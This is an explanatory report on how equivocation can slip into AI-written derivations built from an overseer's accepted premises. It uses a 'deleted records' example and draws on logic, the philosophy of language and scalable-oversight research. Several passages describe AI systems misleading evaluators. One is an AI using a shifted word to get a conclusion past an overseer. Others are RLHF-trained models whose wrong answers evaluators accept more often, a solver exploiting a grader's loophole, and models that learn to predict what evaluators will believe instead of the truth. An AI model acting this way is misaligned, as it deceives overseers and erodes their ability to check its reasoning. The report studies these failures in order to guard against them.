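# Equivocation and shifted meanings when AI derivations reuse a human overseer's premises

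## Background: arguing from premises the overseer already accepts

Equivocation is the use of one word with two meanings in an argument that works only if the meaning stays the same. Logicians have studied it since Aristotle, but it matters in a new way when an AI system argues for a conclusion and a person, the overseer, must decide whether to accept it. The AI system may know far more about the subject than the overseer, so a natural plan is to have it argue only from sentences the overseer already believes. But if a word in those sentences means one thing to the overseer and another in the argument, every step can look right even though the overseer's beliefs don't support the conclusion.

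The plan belongs to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task. Researchers have proposed several protocols, including debate, where two models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI lab using such a protocol in production. Very little writing addresses equivocation in this setting. Most relevant work comes from older fields, chiefly logic and the philosophy of language, and applying it to AI systems takes some inference.

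An overseer who can't check the subject can still check the argument, mostly because testing an argument is often easier than finding one. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) study a user who receives an argument they could not have produced. The user doesn't need to know how the model found its answer. They can question a premise, ask for support for an inference, or propose a counterexample. Suppose an organiser wants to know whether a conference schedule is free of conflicts. If the schedule has J requirements and the organiser checks one of them at random, a schedule with a conflict fails that check with probability at least 1/J, however clever the model is. Each further random check that the schedule passes adds evidence that it has no conflicts.

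Using premises the overseer already accepts shortens the checking further, since only the steps remain. Aristotle's *On Sophistical Refutations* describes a class of "examination-arguments", which reason from premises that the person answering accepts. John Locke wrote in 1690 of pressing someone "with consequences drawn from his own principles or concessions" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies*). He granted that this could produce agreement but doubted it as a way to reach the truth. The arguer need not share the premises. *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* notes that Galileo used the label *ad hominem* for arguments from premises that the opponent accepted and the arguer did not.

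An accepted premise is a sentence the overseer already believes is true, as the overseer understands its words. Because the overseer may be wrong about it, the overseer can hope for only something more modest than truth from the check, and that result depends on a few definitions.

### What a valid derivation guarantees

A derivation is a chain of steps from premises to a conclusion, each offered as following from earlier ones. An argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are in fact true, and a sound argument therefore always has a true conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example along these lines:

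- All tigers are mammals.
- No mammals are scaly animals.
- Therefore, no tigers are scaly animals.

The encyclopedia calls the argument sound. It is valid, but one of its premises is false because pangolins are mammals and have scales, unless "scaly" means having scales of the reptile kind. That ambiguity would be an early example of the problem this report discusses. An overseer, like the encyclopedia's reader, accepts the premises, perhaps wrongly. Validity guarantees that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true too. An overseer who still doubts the conclusion of a valid derivation has to give up at least one premise.

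A broken derivation doesn't by itself give the overseer any reason to believe its conclusion. But it doesn't show that the conclusion is false either, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

Most logicians hold that validity depends on form. If we keep the words "all", "no" and "therefore" and replace the other terms with letters, the tiger argument becomes "all A are B; no B are C; therefore no A are C". Any argument of that form is valid, whatever its subject. Logicians make this exact using interpretations, or readings, which assign meanings to the words of a sentence. On Alfred Tarski's 1936 account, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, a conclusion follows from some premises if no reading of their non-logical words makes all the premises true and the conclusion false.

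A step that passes this test is a formal step, meaning that it is valid whatever the non-logical words mean. Plenty of good reasoning isn't formal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* discusses the step from "Peter is Greg's mother's brother's son" to "Peter is Greg's cousin". The conclusion follows, but only because of what "cousin" means. This is a content step, and an overseer who checks one has to understand the words as well as the pattern.

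You can show that an argument is invalid by describing one possible situation, real or imagined, in which all the premises are true and the conclusion is false. This situation is called a countermodel. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of arguing that John Paul II was a pope because all popes live in the Vatican and he lived there. During his papacy the premises and the conclusion were true, but the argument was still invalid because he could have lived there as a librarian instead.

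Tarski's test lets the words mean anything, but each reading must be uniform, giving a word the same meaning throughout the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states this condition when it calls its opening example valid "if we do not equivocate". Checking form alone can't show whether the condition holds, because someone who replaces words with letters will use the same letter wherever the same word occurs, which hides any change of meaning.

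The review protocol of Zhang and colleagues depends on a similar condition. Its guarantees cover statements with a definite truth value, settled before the review begins. The claim must also stay the same throughout the review, so the guarantees no longer apply if a word in it changes meaning.

### The fourth term

A classical syllogism has three terms. In the tiger argument they are "tigers", "mammals" and "scaly animals", and "mammals" does the work of connecting the other two. Now consider a stock example of equivocation, adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy:

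- Happiness is the end of life.
- The end of life is death.
- Therefore, happiness is death.

"The end of life" means the stopping of life in one premise and the purpose of life in the other. With these meanings written out, the premises are "the stopping of life is death" and "happiness is the purpose of life". They contain four terms, and neither premise connects the stopping of life with its purpose. Logicians call this the fallacy of four terms. It is easy to miss because the repeated phrase looks like a connecting term.

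Aristotle divides deceptive refutations into those that depend on language and those that do not. He counts six kinds that depend on language and lists ambiguity, the double meaning of a word, first.

Aristotle's explanation of why people fall for equivocation still seems right. We can't bring the things themselves into a conversation, so we use their names and assume that whatever holds of the names holds of the things, as people do with counters when they add. But there are more things than names, so one name ends up with several meanings. People who handle names badly then get cheated, just as people who are bad at arithmetic get cheated by someone skilled with the counters.

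Nobody will conclude that happiness is death, because the meanings are too far apart and the conclusion is absurd. The dangerous cases involve closely related meanings, which linguists call polysemy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of "in", as in being in a car and being in trouble. It also distinguishes ambiguity from vagueness and generality, which are similar but don't require two meanings. A vague word such as "bald" has borderline cases, and a general word such as "uncle" covers mothers' brothers and fathers' brothers under a single meaning.

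### The deleted records

Suppose the overseer is a company's data protection officer, who doesn't read code and wants to know whether old customer records are safe. The officer accepts this sentence:

- Deleted records cannot leak.

By "deleted" the officer means unrecoverable. If nobody can get the data back, nobody can leak it, so the sentence is hard to dispute. The officer also has a system log. For every record older than a year, the log has an entry marked "deleted", which the storage software writes when it removes a record from its index, the list it uses to find records. On the strength of the log, the officer accepts a second sentence:

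- Every record older than a year has been deleted.

Here "deleted" means removed from the index, because that is the event the log records. The AI system cites both sentences and concludes:

- No record older than a year can leak.

This argument has the same form as the tiger argument, and the officer accepts both premises, but the conclusion may be false. Suppose a three-year-old record is no longer in the index, but a backup tape in a storeroom still holds a copy. A thief could take the tape and publish the record. Both premises are still true. This record is recoverable, so it does not contradict the premise that unrecoverable records cannot leak, and every record older than a year has left the index. The conclusion is false, so the situation is a countermodel.

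In symbols, let O(x) mean that record x is older than a year, R(x) that it has left the index, U(x) that it is unrecoverable, and L(x) that it can leak. With ∀x for "for every record x", the officer accepts

∀x(U(x) → ¬L(x)) and ∀x(O(x) → R(x)),

and the AI system concludes

∀x(O(x) → ¬L(x)).

R and U are different properties, and no premise links them. The argument would be valid with the added premise that whatever has left the index is unrecoverable, or ∀x(R(x) → U(x)). A stated premise that links one meaning of a word to the other is a bridge premise. If the AI system had written this one down, the officer could have asked the IT department about backups and rejected the premise.

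Aristotle asks for something similar when two words are involved. He writes that if the discussion concerns a "doublet", the conclusion should be about a "doublet" too, and anyone who wants a conclusion about a "cloak" needs to ask a further question to establish that the words mean the same. The need to ask is much less obvious with "deleted" because there is only one word.

The officer hasn't been careless either, because professionals ordinarily use both meanings. In *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) reports what 32 European privacy regulators learned from 764 organisations that handle personal data. Half of the responding regulators raised concerns about deletion in backups. Many organisations had no specific procedure for it, and some said that data leaves their backups only when a newer backup overwrites it. Britain's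 privacy regulator, the ICO, recognises in its guidance *Right to erasure* that an organisation may fulfil an erasure request at once in its live systems while the data stays in the backup for some time.

Engineers call the stronger property "sanitization." *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, from the US standards agency NIST, uses the word for a process that makes access to data infeasible for a given level of effort. That is close to what the officer had in mind, but the log's "deleted" is not evidence that such a process was carried out.

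### How the meaning comes to shift

A speaker can shift a word's meaning on purpose. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), a paper on how people talk about AI, describes speakers who intend two related senses of a word, either for different audiences or to be able to deny one later. It also discusses "sneaky reference", in which a speaker uses a term expecting the listener to misunderstand it. The paper's point is about people, but an AI system with some reason to get the conclusion past the officer could use "deleted" in the same way.

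The shift could also be a by-product of training for approval. Reinforcement learning from human feedback adjusts a model towards outputs that people rate highly, usually using an automated substitute for their ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small models this way, then gave people three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage and ten minutes to judge each computer program. On the reading task, with a reward fitted to that task, evaluators accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0% before the training. On programming, the rate rose by 18.3 percentage points. The models had barely improved at either task. The problems evaluators reported included fabricated evidence and subtle causal fallacies, but not equivocation. Still, a reward for approval would favour any equivocation that evaluators failed to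 notice.

Something similar can happen without further training, when a model keeps revising its work to satisfy a checker. In *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe this in mathematics, where one process writes a proof and another grades it. They cite a test of an earlier system whose internal grader gave full marks to solutions for 28 of 30 hard competition problems, although most of those solutions were completely wrong. They themselves traced the failure to a logical loophole in the grader's instructions, which the solver had exploited.

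The difference in meaning may also come from an honest difference in concepts. An AI system that learned about storage from technical manuals might always use "deleted" to mean removed from the index, and might classify records differently from the officer in other ways too. Its use of the word would be consistent, but it would be taking "Deleted records cannot leak" in a sense the officer never accepted, and the backup tape makes the sentence false in that sense. The broader term "meaning shift" covers both this case and ordinary equivocation. It refers to any unannounced difference between the meaning the overseer gave a word and the meaning the derivation relies on.

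The cause matters a good deal for what the company should do about the AI system, since a deceptive system is a bigger worry than a confused one, but it doesn't affect the logic. Whatever the cause, the officer has accepted that unrecoverable records cannot leak and that old records have left the index, and both can be true while a copy remains in the storeroom. The officer can therefore reject the derivation without first working out why the AI system produced it.

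## When a change of meaning breaks a derivation and when it does no harm

The officer can also accept some derivations without working out what the AI system meant by its words. Suppose a derivation gets from its premises to its conclusion by formal steps alone, which are valid whatever the non-logical words mean. Then:

- On any uniform reading that makes all the premises true, the conclusion is true too.

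The proof goes through the derivation line by line, starting from a uniform reading on which all the premises are true. A formal step never leads from truths to a falsehood on any uniform reading. The first line after the premises follows from them by a formal step, so it is true on the chosen reading. The same holds for each later line, including the conclusion, because it follows by a formal step from lines already shown to be true on that reading.

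If the overseer gives each word one meaning throughout and accepts every premise with those meanings, the conclusion follows in the overseer's sense. The proof never uses the AI system's reading, so what the system meant makes no difference. The proof assumes that logical words such as "all" and "not" keep their usual meaning, and that "every record" covers the same records each time.

The mathematician David Hilbert made a similar point about geometry in an 1899 letter to Gottlob Frege, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frege-Hilbert Controversy*. He wrote that if his "points" were really love, law and chimney-sweeps, and his axioms held for them, then Pythagoras' theorem would hold for them too. Frege objected that logical relations hold between the thoughts that sentences express, and that a sentence with new meanings expresses a new thought. Hilbert's observation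 explains why formal steps are safe, but an overseer also needs Frege's, because the officer accepted a thought about unrecoverable records, not whatever else the same words might express.

### Harmless shifts

Suppose a contractor has destroyed every copy of the old records, including the tapes, and the officer has good evidence of this. The officer now accepts both "Deleted records cannot leak" and "Every record older than a year has been deleted", taking "deleted" to mean unrecoverable in each. The AI system still uses "deleted" to mean removed from the index. In that sense the first premise is false, so the system's argument is unsound as the system means it. The officer can still accept the conclusion, because the steps are formal and both premises are true as the officer reads them.

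A word can change meaning within a derivation without breaking it. In *The Fallacy of Equivocation*, Mac Neil (1993) gives the example of an argument that a short is a small, strong alcoholic drink, that people can finish a small amount in a short time, and that they can therefore finish a short in a short time. "Short" refers first to a drink and later to a length of time, but the argument doesn't need the two meanings to be the same. We can test for this by giving each meaning its own word. The argument still works if we call the drink a "tot", but the argument in the original example fails if we use separate words for the two meanings of "deleted".

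Some shifts are harmless because everything that fits the first meaning also fits the second. Suppose the company's software always removes a record from the index before destroying it, so every destroyed record is also out of the index. The officer knows that the Leeds office's records have been "deleted", meaning destroyed, and that "deleted" records, meaning those out of the index, don't appear in staff searches. It follows that no Leeds record appears in staff searches. The reverse shift, from out of the index to destroyed, is the mistake that left a tape in the storeroom.

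### Four places where a shift does harm

The guarantee for formal steps depends on four conditions, and a meaning shift can mislead the overseer only if one of them fails. The overseer must accept the premises on a single reading, and the derivation must use no other premises. Every step must be formal, and the overseer must use the conclusion in the sense in which it follows from the premises.

In the original deleted-records example, the officer accepted the premises on different readings and the AI system combined them. Writing out both meanings makes this visible:

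| Meaning of "deleted" | "Deleted records cannot leak" | "Every record older than a year has been deleted" |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable | The officer accepts it | The officer has no evidence for it |
| Removed from the index | The officer rejects it | The officer accepts it |

The argument works only if the officer accepts both sentences in the same row, and there is no such row. Van Laar draws up a similar table for a Dutch court case in *Ambiguity in a dialectical perspective*. A man with a suspended licence, who had drunk some beer, walked alongside his car with its engine running and pushed it towards a parking lot. In van Laar's imagined version, the defence argues that the man didn't drive, and that the court has grounds to convict only if he did. The judge agrees that he didn't drive in the strict sense, but the law uses a wider sense, in which he did. Neither sense gives the defence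 two premises that the judge accepts.

The check for this kind of shift is to show the overseer all the premises together, with one meaning written out, and ask again whether they are true. Asking again matters because the overseer may have accepted the premises months apart and from different sources. The same check applies to phrases whose reference depends on when someone uses them. "The latest backup does not contain the record" and "The latest backup is the only copy we keep" might each be true on the day the overseer accepts it, but refer to different tapes.

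A shift can also enter through a sentence that the AI system adds. Suppose the officer has accepted the leak premise and knows that every record older than a year has left the index. The AI system adds a definition: "A record is deleted once the software has removed it from the index." It then concludes, by formal steps, that no record older than a year can leak. But the officer accepted the leak premise with "deleted" in another sense. In that sense, the definition is a factual claim that removal from the index makes a record unrecoverable, and the claim is false. The overseer can catch this by listing every line that doesn't follow from earlier lines, marking those that the AI system supplied, and judging them as premises even if the system labels them definitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a comparable example about people who agree that murder is wrong but disagree about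 whether capital punishment is murder. Someone who argues from the premise that capital punishment requires "murdering human beings" has assumed the answer to the disputed question.

Without the definition, the AI system might reason, "Every record older than a year has left the index, so every record older than a year has been deleted, so none of them can leak." The officer accepts both premises, reading each word the same way throughout, and the system adds no other sentence. The fault is in the content step from "left the index" to "deleted", which is valid in the AI system's sense of "deleted" but not in the officer's. We can detect this by replacing each non-logical word with a made-up one, using the same replacement each time. "Every old record has blicked, so every old record has been glorped" doesn't follow, so the step depended on a meaning. This check would have missed the fault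 in the original example, because "Glorped records cannot leak; every old record has been glorped; so no old record can leak" is valid.

Finally, the mistake may come after a flawless derivation. Suppose a customer asks whether the company still has her three-year-old record. The officer accepts the log premise, knowing that the log is about the index, and the AI system correctly derives that her record "has been deleted". A week later the officer remembers only the conclusion and writes to her that the company no longer holds her data. The officer alone has shifted the meaning. Before acting on a conclusion, the overseer should write it out in the sense the premises had ("her record has left the index") and check whether it still justifies the action. The officer could also ask the IT department to try restoring the record from a tape.

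### Similar faults with different remedies

Suppose the contractor had lied about destroying the tapes. The officer would then accept both premises on a single reading, and the conclusion could still be false, but only because a premise was false, not because a word had changed its meaning. Separating the meanings of "deleted" wouldn't help, and the officer would need to investigate the contractor instead.

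It can be hard to tell a false premise from an equivocation just by reading the argument. Stoneham (2003), in *On Equivocation*, compares two arguments. A biology teacher who argues that some mammals fly because bats are mammals and bats fly isn't equivocating, although "bat" is ambiguous. Someone who argues that some mammals have handles because bats are mammals and bats have handles clearly is. No single meaning of "bat" makes both premises of the second argument true, but that isn't enough to show equivocation. The same would hold if the teacher had said "bats swim", and the teacher would merely be wrong about bats.

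Stoneham argues that equivocation is a fault in a person's reasons. The argument is valid on the single meaning the arguer intends, but the arguer has no reason to believe all the premises when they are read that way. This account adds little in obvious cases, but it is more helpful with an argument such as "equality between all people is impossible because of unavoidable individual differences; socialism presupposes equality between all people; therefore, socialism is mistaken". Whether someone who argues this way equivocates between equal outcomes and equal treatment depends on their reasons for each premise, so we have to ask for them. An overseer can likewise ask an AI system for evidence for every premise under one stated meaning. For the log premise, the system would produce the log, which is evidence only about the index.

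An unstated premise is often innocent. "These records have left the index, so they cannot leak" obviously leaves something out, and a reader will ask what. Equivocation also leaves something out, but the repeated word hides the omission. Palomar College's *Fallacies of Ambiguity* finds such an omission in the argument that slugs are important to forest ecology, so you must be careful not to step on slugs. The missing premises include the claim that slugs as a group are slugs as individuals, which nobody would accept if it were written down.

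A word can be vague and still have only one meaning. If the officer's policy covers "old" records, for example, an eleven-month-old record may be a borderline case. The meaning of "old" shifts only if the derivation draws the line at six months in one step and at two years in another. The overseer can check for this shift in the same way as for "deleted".

### Writing the link down

Once somebody adds the bridge premise R(x) → U(x), that whatever has left the index is unrecoverable, every step in the deleted-records derivation is formal:

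O(x) → R(x), R(x) → U(x), U(x) → ¬L(x); therefore O(x) → ¬L(x).

The bridge is false, of course, but now the officer can see it and ask about it.

The officer may also be able to repair the derivation. Suppose the IT department replies that it overwrites every tape after ninety days and keeps no other copies. A record that left the index last week is still on a tape, so the bridge is false in general. But it is true of records that left the index more than ninety days ago, so the officer can conclude that none of those can leak. This conclusion is weaker than the AI system's, but it may be all the company needs.

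*The Use Of Ambiguous Expressions In Discussions* (1998) describes how an arguer can reply when someone points out an ambiguity. It uses this example: acts prescribed by law are obligatory, and we should disapprove of people who don't do what is obligatory, so we should disapprove of people who don't do what the law prescribes. "Obligatory" seems to mean legally obligatory in one premise and morally obligatory in the other. The arguer can pick one meaning and defend the premise that the other side rejects on that meaning. Or the arguer can say that "obligatory" meant legally or morally obligatory all along, but then has to defend disapproving of every breach of either kind. The arguer can even declare that legal and moral obligation are the same, but declaring this doesn't make it true, and the other side can dispute it. Each reply replaces the ambiguity with an explicit claim that the arguer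 has to defend.

Mac Neil discusses the argument that killing innocent human beings is wrong, that a fetus is an innocent human being, and that killing it is therefore wrong. The philosopher Mary Anne Warren objected that "human being" means a member of the moral community in the first premise and a genetically human being in the second. A defender can reply that whatever is genetically human belongs to the moral community. Most of the real disagreement is about this bridge premise. Mac Neil therefore thinks that we shouldn't reject an argument as equivocal while the shift in meaning is still open to serious debate.

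That seems right for a final verdict on an argument, but an overseer doesn't need one. The officer only has to decide whether to rely on the conclusion, and can wait until somebody defends the link. But overseers may do this whenever they dislike a conclusion. Saul Kripke, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, called it "the lazy man's approach in philosophy to posit ambiguities when in trouble". An overseer who suspects a shift should at least be able to write down the two meanings and say which premise fails on each.

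### Sound for one party, equivocal for another

Suppose the AI system has read the contractor's files and knows that someone destroyed all the old tapes. By "deleted" it means "unrecoverable". On Stoneham's account, the AI system isn't equivocating when it writes the derivation, because it has good evidence for both premises on that one reading. The officer, who has only the log, would be equivocating if they drew the same conclusion from it in the same words.

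*Agent-Relative Fallacies* (2010) argues that this can happen in general, and that reasoning can be fallacious for one person and not for another. Its main example is Suzy, who grew up partly in Australia and partly in the United States. In the example, Australians use "billion" for a million million and Americans use it for a thousand million. Suzy doesn't know exactly how many a billion is, and in each country she means by the word whatever people there mean. She reads in Australia that the US national debt is $13 billion, and in the United States that Bill Gates is worth $53 billion. Both statements are true where she reads them. She concludes that Gates could pay off the debt, but the debt is about 245 times his fortune.

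Suzy has equivocated, although her logic looks fine to her. If both countries had used the American meaning, everything in her head could have been the same, but she would have had one false belief about the debt and would not have equivocated. This argument relies on content externalism, the view that what a person thinks depends partly on their surroundings, including how people around them use words. One objection is that because Suzy treats "billion" as a single concept, it must be one, and she has a false premise instead. *Agent-Relative Fallacies* replies that this amounts to giving up externalism. Externalism is a leading but contested view, and philosophers disagree about what it implies for self-knowledge. Collins (2008), in *Content Externalism and Brute Logical Error*, notes that many have thought it incompatible with the authority we seem to have about our own thoughts.

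An overseer doesn't have to settle whether Suzy has two concepts or one false belief, because she isn't entitled to her conclusion either way. But her case is uncomfortably close to that of the officer, who takes the meaning of "deleted" from lawyers when reading policy and from engineers when reading logs, and may not know exactly what the engineers mean. Even a careful officer won't discover the difference by introspection, but might by tracing each premise to the people it came from.

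The same paper describes another kind of agent-relative fallacy, which depends on what else a person knows. If a stranger on a train makes a claim about string theory, it is a fallacy to believe it on their authority, even if the stranger is the world's leading expert. Someone who knew about the stranger's expertise could reasonably believe it. The paper considers the objection that these two people aren't giving the same argument, because evidence of expertise is part of an appeal to authority. The objection also suggests that an AI system relying on the contractor's files should cite them in its derivation, so that the officer can have the same argument.

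Van Laar goes further and defines equivocation relative to the person being persuaded. An argument is equivocal for a listener if it looks acceptable because they can read it in several ways, but fails for them on each reading. He compares using an ambiguous sentence to failing to argue from the listener's own concessions, and notes that an arguer can equivocate by accident, by misjudging what the listener believes or how they understand a word. If he is right, an AI system has to understand accurately what the overseer means, as well as examine its own reasoning, to rule out equivocation.

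### The trouble with content steps

Very few arguments in ordinary language consist entirely of formal steps. For example, we go from "she is in Paris" to "she is in France" without stating a rule. If AI systems argue the same way, the guarantee for formal steps covers little of what they write.

The usual remedy is to turn content steps into formal ones by adding premises. The step about Peter and Greg, for example, becomes formal if we add that anyone's mother's brother's son is their cousin. Frege described something similar in mathematics in 1914, when he said that mathematicians may be unable to prove a truth until somebody breaks one of its concepts into simpler parts. Even with the added premises, the overseer has to understand the words, but can now check each word separately in the premises instead of in the steps.

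Requiring a stated premise for every content step makes the list of premises longer. "Record A is older than record B, and B is older than C, so A is older than C" needs a premise about how "older than" works, unless we count "older than" as a logical word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Tarski left open where to draw the line between logical words and others. An overseer who had to approve hundreds of such trivial premises would probably stop reading them, and might then approve a bad bridge premise along with the rest. A sensible compromise is to allow content steps that depend on words nobody in the company uses in two ways, and to require stated premises for words like "deleted".

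Some steps can't be repaired this way because they were never meant to be certain. If every swan anyone has observed is white, it is reasonable to expect the next one to be white. We could make the step formal by adding "All swans are white", but that premise is false, and the observations didn't establish it. An AI system might similarly argue that no deleted record has leaked in ten years, so deleted records are unlikely to leak next year. The guarantee for formal steps doesn't apply to this argument, but a change of meaning can still spoil it. If the company destroyed its old records for the first nine years and has only removed them from the index since, nine of the ten years without a leak are evidence about a different kind of deletion.

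## When the AI and the overseer divide the world differently

The two meanings of "deleted" were easy to separate once somebody looked, because lawyers and engineers each have a settled use for the word. Separating meanings is harder when a word has no established second sense. An AI system may have a different ontology from the overseer's, meaning that it has learned to describe the world in terms of different kinds of things and properties. A word that seems clear to the overseer may then have no exact counterpart in the system's ontology, so the system has to map it to a similar concept.

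### Two models of one world

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has described this situation formally. He starts with a person whose model of the world has four parts:

- S is the set of possible histories of the world, as the person imagines them.
- P gives the probability of each history.
- Ω is the set of possible observations, such as videos.
- O gives the observation that each history would produce.

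To answer a question q after seeing a video ω, the person works out how likely each history is, given the video, and reads the answer off from that:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)).

"Answer" stands for the ordinary meaning of the person's language. It takes a question (such as whether there is a cat in the room) and probabilities for the histories in S, and returns a reply.

The AI system receives the same observations but has its own histories S′, probabilities P′ and function O′. English questions have an obvious meaning for histories in S, but not for those in S′. For example, the person may think of the world as made of rigid objects, so it makes sense to ask how many are in a bag. The AI system may describe the same bag as many small parts that move continuously and sometimes join into wholes, so it has no ready count of objects. Or "tree" may be a basic category for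 the person, while the system sorts plants so differently that none of its categories contains exactly the trees.

An honest answer therefore needs a map c from S′ to S, which translates each of the AI system's histories into the person's terms. For the bag, c groups the parts into objects. For a garden, it sorts the plants as the person would. The system first works out what is happening in its own terms, then translates, and only then answers:

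IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω))).

The translation usually loses information. If the AI system's model includes bacteria and the person's doesn't, c drops the bacteria, and the person learns only that Alice is sick for no apparent reason. Christiano at first expected such losses to be a severe problem, but he tentatively came to think they are probably manageable, because events we can't understand are a problem only if they have consequences we can understand.

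### How a true premise becomes a different claim

Christiano's picture deals with questions, but we can extend it to premises. An accepted premise is true in some of the histories in S. Its correct counterpart for the AI system is the set of histories in S′ that c translates into those histories. If the system interprets the premise as any other set, the meaning has shifted.

Suppose the data protection officer thinks of a customer record as a single thing that either exists or is gone. The AI system's model has no records in it, only fragments of data on disks. Somehow it has learned to count a record as existing only if all the fragments are on one disk. The officer accepts the sentence "A record that is gone cannot leak". Here are three arrangements of the same fragments:

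| Arrangement | Correct translation | AI system's translation | Can the record leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on one disk | Exists | Exists | Yes |
| Spread over three disks | Exists | Gone | Yes, if someone puts it back together |
| All overwritten | Gone | Gone | No |

As the officer understands the premise, it covers only the last row and is true. The AI system's translation also covers the second row, where the premise is false. If the company rarely spreads a record over several disks, the officer and the AI system could talk about records for years without disagreeing.

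This difference is harmless by itself, because the guarantee for formal steps doesn't depend on how the AI system reads the premises. It becomes dangerous when the system adds its own premise, such as "Every record older than a year is gone". The officer wants premises like this because the system knows more about the disks. But if the old records are spread over three disks, the new premise is true only in the system's sense, and the officer will combine it with a sentence accepted in a different sense.

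One of Christiano's ideas for finding a good translation would catch this error. We can translate a situation and then imagine a change to it, or we can imagine the change first and translate afterwards. With a good translation the results should match:

c(f′(t, s′)) = f(t, c(s′)),

where t is the change, and f′ and f work out its effect in the AI system's model and the person's. Let t be the copying of everything on the three disks onto one. In the system's model this brings the fragments together, so the record now "exists". But the system had translated the earlier arrangement as "gone", and in the officer's model nobody can bring back a record that is gone by copying disks. The results don't match, so the translation is wrong. Christiano found the idea appealing but couldn't make it work in general. The difficulty is identifying the same change inside the AI system's model without relying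 on a translation that may itself be bad.

An exact copy of the person's ontology may not be necessary. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, represent a person's ontology as a list of features, each present to some degree in any course of events. They show that a different list can replace the person's if weighted sums of its features give the person's features, in a way that fits what the person believes on seeing each observation. Their theorems concern inferring what people value from their feedback, so applying them to the meaning of premises would take more work. Lang and Forré also offer only a preliminary proposal for using the theorems in practice.

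### Words that track appearances

An AI system might not learn to translate correctly even if it is capable of doing so. If developers train it by rewarding answers that people judge to be right, HumanAnswer and IntendedAnswer earn the same reward as long as nothing misleads the people. HumanAnswer may also be easier to learn, because it needs only the person's model of the world and not the map c, which could be very complicated. Christiano thought this plausible but wasn't confident of it.

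A system that learned HumanAnswer would in effect be using a different translation:

c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′)).

The translation c* starts from what is really happening, works out what the person would see, and then works out what the person would conclude. If a hacked camera shows a cat in an empty room, c* translates this as a room with a cat in it, whereas c translates it as a room with a hacked camera. In the officer's case, "gone" would come to mean that everything the officer looks at makes the record appear gone. This shift in meaning would be very hard to discover, because the results of the officer's usual checks would all match the AI system's claims.

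Lang and Forré describe an early experiment in which people judged videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but looked as if it was holding it, and the evaluators mistakenly approved. A system that learned the word "grasped" from those verdicts could easily apply it to both real and apparent grasps.

Better feedback doesn't fully solve this. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider an AI system that learns to label code as correct or incorrect from an engineer's verdicts. Even if every verdict during training is right, the system may learn to predict the engineer's verdicts instead of whether the code is correct. It will then mislabel code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. They prove that no training method based only on behaviour can rule this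 out with certainty, if the method doesn't favour some fully capable systems over others and the evaluator would make mistakes somewhere outside training. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every fully capable system will predict the evaluator's verdicts.

This proof assumes that the developers and the AI system describe the world with the same variables, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore does not address the problem of different ontologies. They wonder what an honest answer would be when a question is about something that corresponds to nothing in the system's model. This problem is separate from the obstacle they proved, which an overseer would still face after managing to remove every difference in ontology.

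### Switching worlds without noticing

We might hope that an honest AI system could find a change of meaning by examining its own reasoning. There is a well-known thought experiment about a person who can't. It uses Twin Earth, an imaginary planet that looks exactly like Earth to anyone living there. Someone secretly moves Peter, an opera fan, to Twin Earth in his sleep, and he stays for years. If content externalism is right, and what we think depends partly on our surroundings, his words gradually come to refer to things on Twin Earth. Philosophers call this slow switching. Tyler Burge introduced it in 1988, and Paul Boghossian used it to raise a problem about reasoning. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Problem with Critical Reasoning*, Peter argues:

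- Pavarotti once swam in Lake Taupo.
- The singer I heard yesterday is Pavarotti.
- Therefore, the singer I heard yesterday once swam in Lake Taupo.

Peter remembers the swim from his time on Earth, so the first "Pavarotti" refers to the singer on Earth. Yesterday he heard the singer on Twin Earth, who has the same name and, let's suppose, has never swum in a lake. Both premises are true and the conclusion is false. The argument will still look valid to Peter however long he reflects on it.

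Boghossian's later chapter, *Further thoughts on the transparency of mental content*, presents the problem as three claims that can't all be true: a rational person can avoid simple fallacies by reflection alone, Peter can't avoid them this way, and Peter is fully rational. The first claim is attractive because we want to distinguish people who lack information from people who mishandle the information they have. If Peter needs to learn about his travels before he can recognise an invalid inference, that distinction becomes harder to draw. Boghossian counts this against externalism.

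Many externalists reply that Peter doesn't equivocate. *Unsafe reasoning* (Faria, 2009) explains an account, defended by Burge and Stephen Schiffer, on which a later use of a word can take its reference from an earlier one, as a pronoun does. Peter's second premise then means that the singer he heard yesterday is the man he remembers. The argument is valid, but this premise is false because Peter is mistaken about who was singing. Peter Ludlow also treats the argument as valid, but Ludlow thinks that Peter's memories now represent the past in terms of his present surroundings. Both uses of the name then refer to the singer on Twin Earth, and the false premise is the one about the swim.

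De Sá Pereira (2019), in *Dangerous Liaisons*, doesn't think the pronoun account helps much. Even if it removes the equivocation, Peter could be making either of two arguments, one about each planet, and he can't tell which. This seems right, and it matters for oversight because a reasoner who doesn't know which argument it is making can't explain it accurately to others.

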